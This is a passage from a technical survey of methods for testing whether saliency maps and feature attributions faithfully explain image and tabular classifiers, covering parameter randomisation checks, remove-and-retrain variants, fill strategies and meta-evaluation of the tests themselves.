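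Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on smaller networks and on a large ImageNet network, which they randomised in 17 stages. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the ReLUs, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. They reported that the maps from these two failing methods did not change however much of the model they randomised.

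This finding is now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* reports that Adebayo later pointed to work by Sixt and colleagues (2020), which attributes the unchanging maps to faulty implementations. Those faults may not fully explain the finding, since guided backpropagation still did worse than the gradient in later experiments.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

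For example, suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the gradient is (1, 2, −1) in the trained model and (−2, −1, 1.5) in a random one. Gradient × input gives (0, 1.8, −0.8) for the trained model and (0, −0.9, 1.2) for the random one. The two bright pixels stand out in both maps, but with opposite signs. The first pixel correctly gets zero in both, because a pixel that equals its baseline contributes nothing in any model.

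In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a second model until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a model trained on the true labels. The gradient explanations changed substantially. The guided backpropagation explanations changed too, but they still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, even though the second model had learned nothing general about digits. Someone who saw only this picture could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

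### Noise gets the best score

The test needs a number for how similar two maps are. A common choice is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in its formula:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

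Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the pixel values in the same patch of maps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero. If both variances are also 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009, so the SSIM is close to zero, which is nearly the best possible result on this test.

A method that ignored the model and drew a new random number for every pixel would therefore do extremely well. The gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain the gradient's good results. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the explanation.

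### Randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact

Suppose the lower layers of the loan model compute the smaller of the two debts and pass only that number upwards. Income then cannot affect the score, whatever random numbers the tester puts in the upper layers. A faithful explanation must assign zero to income both before and after the change, which makes the two explanations more alike. Binder and colleagues make this argument for any network whose lower layers do not respond to some part of the input.

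Their second argument concerns skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When they randomised one late layer in such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. Since the model's behaviour had changed little, a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

Even without skip connections, strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues' formula can be applied to two equally large groups of units with random weights, where every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the formula gives a chance of at most about 3% that the weak group outweighs it. The image regions that produced the strong signals are therefore likely to dominate the explanation after randomisation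 as well.

These arguments help explain why the randomisation test and the tests that remove features favour different methods. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurred the 30 regions that each explanation ranked highest, and measured the drop in the model's prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but those three did better on the randomisation test.

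Five of the six researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise does not depend on which method one prefers. They accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but they advise using the test only to check whether an explanation responds to randomisation, and never to rank methods that pass.

### The result also depends on the task

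A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained model should rely on the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to it, because the background is blank. If the explanation maps for the two networks look alike, the task may be the reason.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which trained and random models should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a model to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. For the trained network, maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the photograph that determined the label, while maps from a random network highlighted both photographs.

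The evidence is mostly example pictures, and the model for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate. Still, one clear change is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the model, though not to show that it responds enough to be useful for an ordinary classifier. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods, because both methods they tested passed.

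### Two repaired versions

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) kept the test's principle but proposed two new versions to try to fix its measurement. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives the details and results.

To deal with noise, *Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomisation test) averages the explanations for 50 noisy copies of the input under each model, then compares the two averages. The researchers also randomised from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers could not keep passing on their old signals. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

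*Efficient MPRT* does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. The tester sorts the attribution values into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread out. With $e$ for the original explanation and $\hat e$ for the explanation of a fully randomised model, the result is the relative rise:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

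If 90% of the pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomisation spreads them evenly over the two bins, the entropy becomes 0.693, a relative rise of 1.13. An explanation that is pure noise shows little rise, because its entropy is about the same before and after randomisation. But the histogram does not include pixel positions, so if every value moved to a different pixel, the relative rise would be zero even though the explanation had changed.

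The repaired version changed the rankings considerably and placed guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions did worse than they had on the original test, though a few real methods sometimes ranked below them. No method was best on all the tasks.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the three versions' reliability from 0 to 1 in 16 combinations of task and explanation methods. The efficient version scored highest in nine and the smooth version in seven, but the winning scores were only between 0.55 and 0.74, and many differences were small. Every method's explanations changed to some degree when the researchers randomised the model, so every method passed the yes-or-no test.

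### How much change is enough?

Adebayo and colleagues never specified how different two maps had to be, but *Evaluating the overall sensitivity* sets a threshold. In earlier research, people had rated the similarity of image pairs with an SSIM of 0.99 or more as "excellent". The paper therefore counts an explanation as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99. Overall sensitivity is 1 minus the SSIM, averaged over all layers and images, and a method passes if its score is at least 0.01.

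The researchers randomised five networks one layer or block at a time, with 8 to 19 layers or blocks per network, and used seven methods to explain the networks' outputs on 900 ImageNet photographs. All seven methods passed on every network. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had their lowest scores on three of the five networks, while LIME reached the maximum score of 1.0 on one network.

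This threshold is very low. A method could ignore nine of ten layers and still pass with a sensitivity of only 0.1 to the tenth layer, because its average would be 0.01. LIME's perfect score may also be misleading. Because LIME perturbs inputs at random, two runs on an unchanged model can give different maps, and that difference would count as sensitivity under SSIM.

Another approach is to check whether the explanation responds to the same parameters as the prediction. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), Tan repeatedly switches off random groups of parameters in one layer and measures how much the model's confidence changes and how similar the new explanation is to the original. After 10,000 repetitions per layer, every group has an estimated effect on the prediction and another on the explanation. The *sensitivity consistency* is the rank correlation between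 these two sets of effects. It is 1 if both sets rank the groups in the same order. Tan applies the same procedure to patches of the input.

This answers part of Binder and colleagues' objection, because an explanation gains nothing by changing when the prediction does not. Tan tested six methods, using 100 images for the parameter version and 1,000 for the input version:

- On handwritten digits, parameter consistency was low for every method, from 0.14 for Grad-CAM to 0.32 for integrated gradients.
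- On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it fell further. DeepLIFT, a fast approximation to integrated gradients, was among the best with an average somewhat above 0.1, and layer-wise relevance propagation was about level with random explanations.
- In the input version, layer-wise relevance propagation dropped from 0.609 on digits to −0.012 on CIFAR-10, while DeepLIFT kept 0.351.

It is hard to tell whether the low numbers reflect bad explanations or a bad test. Tan acknowledges that switching off parts of a model or an image at random may produce unrealistic cases that make the results less reliable. As a further check, 21 people rated explanations of ImageNet photographs, and integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well both in these ratings and on the input version of the test. But the ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithful they are to the model.

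### An explanation can pass and still be wrong

The linear model $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has gradient $(w_1, w_2)$. An explanation that gives $(w_2, w_1)$ changes whenever the parameters do, but it assigns each feature the other's weight.

A more drastic example is to reverse the sign of every number in an attribution, so that the most helpful feature becomes the most harmful. Doing this to the explanations from both the trained and the randomised model doesn't change their rank correlation or the value of the SSIM formula, so the reversed attribution gets the same result as the original on the randomisation test. Its sensitivity consistency is also the same, because that too depends on a rank correlation between explanations. These tests compare explanations with each other and don't check whether an attribution predicts what the model will do.

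Researchers can easily read too much into a passed randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' test to the maps that its image classifier produces. The maps changed a lot after randomisation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result rules out a map that depends on the image alone, but it does not show that the map highlights the right regions. Tests that alter the input address that question more directly.

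### When people want the explanation to stay the same

Retraining also changes a model's parameters, but here people often want the explanation to stay the same. A lender that retrains its model on the same data, starting from different random numbers, might hope to give applicants the same reasons as before.

Faithful explanations of two models may have to differ even when the models predict almost equally well. Suppose overdue bills and card debt nearly always rise and fall together among past applicants. One training run could then produce a model that relies mainly on overdue bills, and another a model that relies mainly on card debt.

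Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this conflict into a theorem. Their attributions measure a feature's importance to a whole model rather than to one output, for example by averaging the size of its Shapley values over a dataset. They define three properties of a ranking of features:

- *Faithful*: it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
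- *Stable*: it is the same for every model that the training might produce.
- *Complete*: it always places one of two features above the other, with no ties.

The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put one of the two debts first, say overdue bills. A stable ranking must then put overdue bills first for both models. But the second model gives card debt the higher attribution, so a faithful ranking of that model must put card debt first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

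Caraker and colleagues use "faithful" in a weaker sense than it has elsewhere. They take the attributions as given and require only that the ranking match them, so a ranking can be faithful in this sense even if the attributions misrepresent the model.

The theorem also assumes what they call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks one higher and another ranks the other higher. Correlation alone does not guarantee this. If repayment depended far more on overdue bills than on card debt, every good model might put overdue bills first. Caraker and colleagues derive the property for features that are interchangeable in the data, if the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Each feature then comes first in half of the models.

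Gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, can amplify a chance choice between two correlated features. The feature that the first tree uses captures the information the two share, which leaves less for the other to add. For a correlation of $\rho$, an idealised calculation makes the first feature's attribution $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. The imbalance was much smaller in experiments at that correlation, where the trees used the first feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on their depth.

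This kind of instability seems common. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so retraining can change which of them appears as the main reason for a refusal.

### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy is to train many models and average the attributions. If two features are interchangeable and each dominates in half of the models, their average attributions are equal. The ranking is then stable but no longer complete, because it leaves the two features tied.

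Caraker and colleagues compared this with other approaches on artificial data. The table gives the *flip rate*, which is how often the order of two correlated features reverses between repetitions, so lower is better:

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Average of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Ranking only the clear differences | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

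The method in the last row leaves a pair unranked if the confidence intervals of the pair's attributions overlap. Its flip rates are lower partly because it ranked only about 55% of the pairs. Even with one model, the rates are well below the 50% that the theory gives for perfectly interchangeable features.

Averaging over more models takes more computation, and the number of models needed depends on how close the features are. For one pair of measurements in a breast-cancer dataset, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues' formula gives the number needed as about 120.

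Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. The average reflects what models trained this way tend to rely on, but only one of those models refused the applicant. If a tester randomised that model's parameters, only one of the 25 attributions in the average would change, so the average could stay nearly the same. That would count against it on the parameter randomisation test.

Reporting the spread across the models as well as the average would at least show how much they disagree. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, adapted the randomisation tests to explanations that include a measure of uncertainty. They found that ensembles, which combine several models, consistently passed these tests with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LIME. When someone needs to know what one deployed model does, Caraker and colleagues recommend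 giving that model's own attributions next to the average, with a warning that retraining could change them.

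## Do the altered inputs distort the results?

Some alterations produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call *out of distribution*. Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares does this, while setting a loan applicant's overdue bills to zero still gives the model an ordinary applicant. If the score falls when the squares are added, the cause may be the strangeness of the picture and not the loss of what the squares cover.

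In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues masked parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, mislabelled it as a "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they masked the most important regions, the least important or random ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this example to illustrate how masking can add information as well as remove it, since a picture full of blank squares looks something like a crossword. The fill colour can also mislead a model. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when part of the photograph was blacked out.

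If almost any mask ruins the prediction, removing the top-ranked features lowers the score a lot for every explanation, good or bad.

### Removing features and retraining

One remedy is to let a model get used to the altered pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
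2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better, because it suggests that the attribution found the pixels that mattered.

They repeated this for five shares of pixels, from 10% to 90%, and trained five models each time.

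Their main argument for retraining comes from an experiment that removed pixels at random. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a model retrained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still in the pictures, but the original model could not use it.

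On all three collections of photographs, three popular methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

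Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining: the model in step 4 is different from the one that the attributions explain. Suppose a lender's past applicants with low incomes also tended to have overdue bills, and the lender's model uses only the bills. An attribution that credits only the bills is correct. If the tester deletes the bills and retrains, the new model can learn to use income instead. Its accuracy may then hardly fall, which would give the correct attribution a bad score.

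The artificial data used to validate ROAR shows that retraining can also hide a model's reliance on certain features. Only four of the 16 features carry information about the label. The other twelve were removed first, which was considered the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features started to be removed. This was taken as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features also contain a shared noise term, and a least-squares model gives the twelve uninformative ones some weight because they help it cancel that noise. The original model therefore did rely on them. The retrained model could cancel the noise in other ways, so ROAR measured which features were needed to predict the label rather than which ones the original model used.

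### The shape of the gap can reveal the class

Altered inputs can also make an explanation look worse by revealing the correct class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a model that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester removes it. This leaves a grey gap where the object was, and a retrained model can infer the class from the gap's position.

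They describe this leakage with *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information the altered image gives once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known.

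In the left-or-right example, the background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask completely reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained model can then be perfectly accurate even though the object has been removed. If the tester could fill the gap invisibly, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

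In practice, masks leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

Their remedy, *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), makes the gap harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, then adds a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the tester solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

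With a fixed fill, removing the highest-ranked pixels first gave a ranking of eight attribution methods that had no correlation (−0.01) with the ranking from removing the lowest-ranked first. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also stopped making much difference. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99% and lets the tester examine the original model instead of a retrained one.

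### Blurred maps and negative attributions

Better ways of filling in removed pixels do not eliminate every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used the model. A retrained model was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. A compact gap removes more information because the neighbours of a scattered pixel largely repeat what it shows.

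An attribution map can therefore score better just by being blurry. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods and repeated the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Some improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. The bias may still explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects.

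Song and colleagues also prove that a better ROAR result need not mean a more informative attribution. For example, suppose the inputs are two coin flips and the label is the first flip. Some attributions rank the first coin higher and others the second, depending on the model. Replacing them all with an attribution that always ranks the first coin higher improves the ROAR result, because removing the first coin always removes the information needed to predict the label. But this attribution is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any particular one.

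Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute the poor results of standard methods to ROAR's hidden assumption that removing the features most important to the model leaves almost nothing in the data to reveal the class. But a model need not use everything in the data, and the retrained model learns from whatever information the original left unused.

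Negative attributions make this worse. ROAR removes features from the highest attribution down, so it removes those with large negative values last, and they can be highly informative. For example, stripes might raise a classifier's raw output for "cat" by 1 and for "tiger" by 2. If the two outputs were equal before, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The stripes correctly get a negative attribution for "cat", although they are evidence of a cat of some kind. After the tester removes the positive features, a retrained model can still use the stripes.

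In an example that used integrated gradients and removed 90% of the features, ranking features by size regardless of sign left accuracy 6% lower than random removal did. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. When they squared the attributions, which discards the signs, their three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better.

Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test: they keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest, and count high accuracy as good. The version that needs the least computation adjusts only the model's last layer, using 10% of the training data, so most of the original model is unchanged. In this version, integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on all three small datasets. They count this in the test's favour because theory led them to expect it. But they expected it partly because integrated gradients use a baseline, and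 the test replaces the removed features with the same baseline, which gives the method an advantage. Reversing the test also reverses the effect of leakage. If the shape of the kept region reveals the class, accuracy rises and the attribution scores better.

### Training the model on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model (trains it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing, without using any explanations. Because the gaps are random, the model cannot learn to predict the class from their shape, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used for every attribution method.

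The tester then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, but never more of the input than was missing during fine-tuning. If that limit is 10% of a 1,000-pixel image, a tester who wants to remove half of a 400-pixel explanation can remove only 100 pixels instead of 200. The result is the average fall in accuracy over many such selections. A second version removes low-ranked features in the same way, and a small fall is good in that version.

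To check the test, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew. They started with an established method and mixed in more and more random noise, which gave six versions from intact to entirely random. A good test should rank them in that order. The table gives the rank correlation with the known order when the tester removes top-ranked features from images. Here 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal (the original figures have the opposite sign):

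| Images and starting method | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ROAR almost always ranked the noisiest explanations first. The fourth column uses the same random selection as F-Fidelity but without fine-tuning, and it matches F-Fidelity in three of the four rows. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing less at a time. When the lowest-ranked features were removed instead, all four tests recovered the order perfectly.

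Results differed on other kinds of data. On sensor readings from a boiler, removing low-ranked features gave a correlation of 0.86 for F-Fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for plain removal. On two text datasets, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language models being robust to missing words, and recommend the simpler test for text.

The check assumes that the starting explanation is good, since adding noise to a bad one need not make it worse. It shows only that a test can tell an explanation from a noisier copy of itself, which is easier than choosing between two different methods.

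### Subtracting the explanation from the input

All of these tests either remove a pixel or leave it alone. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that this makes the tests insensitive to differences between attributions. For example, two records from different classes might differ by 1 in the first feature, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. The attribution (1, 2, 0) matches those differences, while (2, 1, 0) swaps the first two. A retrained model can tell the records apart until both of those features are removed, so accuracy falls at the same point for both attributions.

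GOAR instead subtracts a multiple of the attribution from the input, which changes every feature in proportion to its attribution. A retrained model could learn to recognise the subtracted pattern, so the tester adds a little noise and passes the result through a *diffusion model*, a generator that turns noisy images into realistic ones. The tester then retrains the classifier at increasing strengths of subtraction and counts the examples it has misclassified at any strength so far.

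Park and colleagues compared the results with known answers from simple, interpretable models. One measure was the overlap between an attribution's top features and the truly important ones. On a census dataset, this overlap had a correlation of 0.97 with GOAR's results and −0.75 with ROAR's. On a credit dataset, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.63. GOAR did not perform best on every measure. On the census data, its results had a correlation of only 0.15 with a measure based on the signs of the attributions.

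However, the known answers may favour GOAR. For a linear model such as logistic regression, they are the model's weights, which the gradient also returns. Moving an input against the weights is the fastest way to lower a linear model's score, so GOAR and the known answers both concern directions of change. In Park and colleagues' experiments on real data, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best. Cai and colleagues ranked integrated gradients above both, although the two teams used some of the same image collections and both set out to correct ROAR.

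GOAR also depends heavily on the diffusion model. Without it, every attribution method did worse than random. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

### Forty ways to fill a gap

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the removal rule matters when the rest of the test stays the same. They tried five ways of filling the gaps, using the average colour, a piece of another training photograph, a colour from the same picture, an extension of the surrounding pixels, or a diffusion model. Combining these with four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 gave 40 set-ups, and they ranked the same attribution methods under each. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the highest-ranked patches first, and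 23 when they removed the lowest-ranked first.

To compare the fills, they removed patches at random and recorded the average score for the original class. A high average means that the model can still use what is left of the picture. The diffusion model's fills scored highest. Pieces of other photographs look natural but scored badly because they contradict the rest of the image. The choice of fill affected the average more than patch size, patch shape or model did, but the model still mattered. Of two versions of ResNet-50 with the same design, the one trained on heavily altered images stayed confident when flat colour covered most of a photograph. A person therefore cannot judge by eye how strange an altered input is to a particular model.

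The random average also helps explain why the two removal orders disagree. Suppose a harsh fill makes the random average 0.2. Removing the highest-ranked patches first can then beat random removal by at most 0.2, because the score cannot go below zero, while removing the lowest-ranked patches first can beat it by up to 0.8. With a gentle fill and a random average of 0.8, these limits swap, so each order separates good methods from bad ones only under some fills.

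Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two in the *symmetric relevance gain*:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{average score, lowest-ranked first} - \text{average score, highest-ranked first}$$

The random average cancels out, and the best possible value is 1 whatever the fill. This is essentially the quantity Zhou and Shah optimised, which is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over a ranking. It reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom of the rankings.

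In their final comparison, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same fill as the test and 0.40 with the worst-performing mismatched fill. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, the gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Using the same fill as the test helps, but here Shapley values scored highest even without it.

### The removal rule is part of what a test measures

The formula for comprehensiveness doesn't specify how to remove features, and a single theory that defined faithfulness by "the effect of removing features" would have the same gap. To determine a result, the definition must also state what replaces the features, how large the removed pieces are, how many are removed at once, and whether the model may adapt to the change.

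Each of these choices changes what the test measures. Grey patches on an unchanged model show how that model reacts to grey patches, which is relevant for a camera whose lens may be partly covered. ROAR measures which pixels hold information that a new model could not find elsewhere. F-Fidelity tests a model closely related to the original that has learned to handle missing inputs. A lender who must describe the factors behind a refusal needs evidence about the model that made it, so evidence from a retrained model is indirect at best.

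The symmetric relevance gain suggests that a theory may not have to specify every detail, since a well-chosen criterion can give nearly the same ranking under many fills. But the experiments showing this stability used only one network design and one collection of photographs. A criterion can also be stable across fills without measuring what the user of an explanation wants to know.

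## How reliable are the tests when they are tested themselves?

Researchers call the testing of tests *meta-evaluation*. They have no correct explanations to check a test against, but they can check whether its results are consistent. Psychologists, who face the same problem with tests of intelligence or personality, call this consistency *reliability* and distinguish it from *validity*, which a test has if it measures what it is meant to measure. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied both ideas to tests of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They point out that a test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, a test that always ranked attribution methods alphabetically would be perfectly reliable but would not measure faithfulness.

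### Agreement between images and between tests

Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as an examiner who grades every attribution method, with the test as the marking scheme. If the test is reliable, the examiners should rank the methods in much the same order. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they do:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from random rankings. If every image gives the same ranking, alpha is 1. If $D_o$ is 80% of $D_e$, alpha is 0.2, and nobody can predict with much confidence which method will do best on the next image.

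Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether two tests give similar results for the same explanations, and whether an image that gets a high result with one attribution method gets a high result with the others. They used one network for CIFAR-10 photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector. The tests were the AOPC, with pixels removed from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in the network's score when that pixel alone changes. They found that the tests could be statistically unreliable for individual images, that the choice of replacement pixel values could affect the results a good deal, and that the tests did not measure the same thing. An average over thousands of images may still be steady, but someone refused a loan needs to know whether the explanation of that particular decision is faithful.

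These checks can mislead in both directions. A reliable test can produce a low alpha if the gradient really is more faithful than other methods on some photographs and less faithful on others. High agreement between methods may also come from the photographs rather than the test's reliability. According to *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses the checks, an image's results should rise and fall together across methods because the model is the same for all of them. But if the model's prediction is easily disrupted by changes to one photograph, every explanation of it will get a high AOPC, good or bad.

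The same problem affects a comparison of insertion and deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran both tests on eight attribution methods with ImageNet photographs. For each method, they correlated the two tests' results across the photographs, scoring both so that higher was better. The correlations were between −0.64 and −0.72, and Vandersmissen and Oramas concluded that the two tests define a good explanation in opposite ways. Some of this disagreement may have little to do with the explanations. If a network classifies a photograph with very high confidence, its score stays high as pixels are removed, which worsens the deletion result, and recovers early as they are restored, which improves the insertion result.

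But the methods' average scores also conflict, and differences between the photographs cannot explain that, because every method was tested on the same ones. Integrated gradients came first of eight methods on deletion but seventh on insertion. RISE, whose inventors also proposed both tests, came first on insertion but sixth on deletion. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the deletion and insertion averages is −0.62.

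The texture of the maps partly explains this. RISE and Grad-CAM produce broad patches, which do well on insertion, while gradient-based methods produce scattered dots, which do well on deletion. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the SmoothGrad maps, the insertion score rose from 0.387 to 0.565 and the deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.101 to 0.109 (lower is better). Blurring adds no information about the model, as Song and colleagues argued about retraining tests.

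Faithfulness measures also disagree on tabular data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three measures on five datasets. They combined three attribution methods with four baselines, repeated each combination three times, and added random explanations. For linear models they also added explanations they took to be correct, which made 42 sets of explanations to rank. The measures' rankings showed "little consensus".

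One of their three measures was a poor candidate from the start because it rates a set of explanations by how closely its overall shape resembles the other sets, without measuring the effect of any perturbation. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, if most of the sets are bad, it will probably pick a bad one. We can therefore learn little about the other two measures from its disagreement with them. But those two, PGI and an ablation curve, also disagreed with each other, even though both rely on perturbation. The ablation curve tracks the model's performance as features are perturbed in ranked order.

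Shanklin and colleagues proved that sound criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so two tests that disagree may both be valid. However, tests with low agreement can't be treated as interchangeable measures of one quantity.

### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

A single test can also rank explanation methods differently when its settings change. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, ran deletion tests, where a lower score is better, on images of handwritten digits. When they replaced pixels with random noise, the gradient came first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP came first with 19.31 and the gradient scored 22.96. Both replacements are common in published work.

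They then asked how far a researcher could get by picking settings on purpose. They allowed three kinds of replacement, three numbers of pixels per step, and a choice of whether to rescale the attributions first. This gives 18 combinations, all of which a reviewer would probably accept. On 500 chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win:

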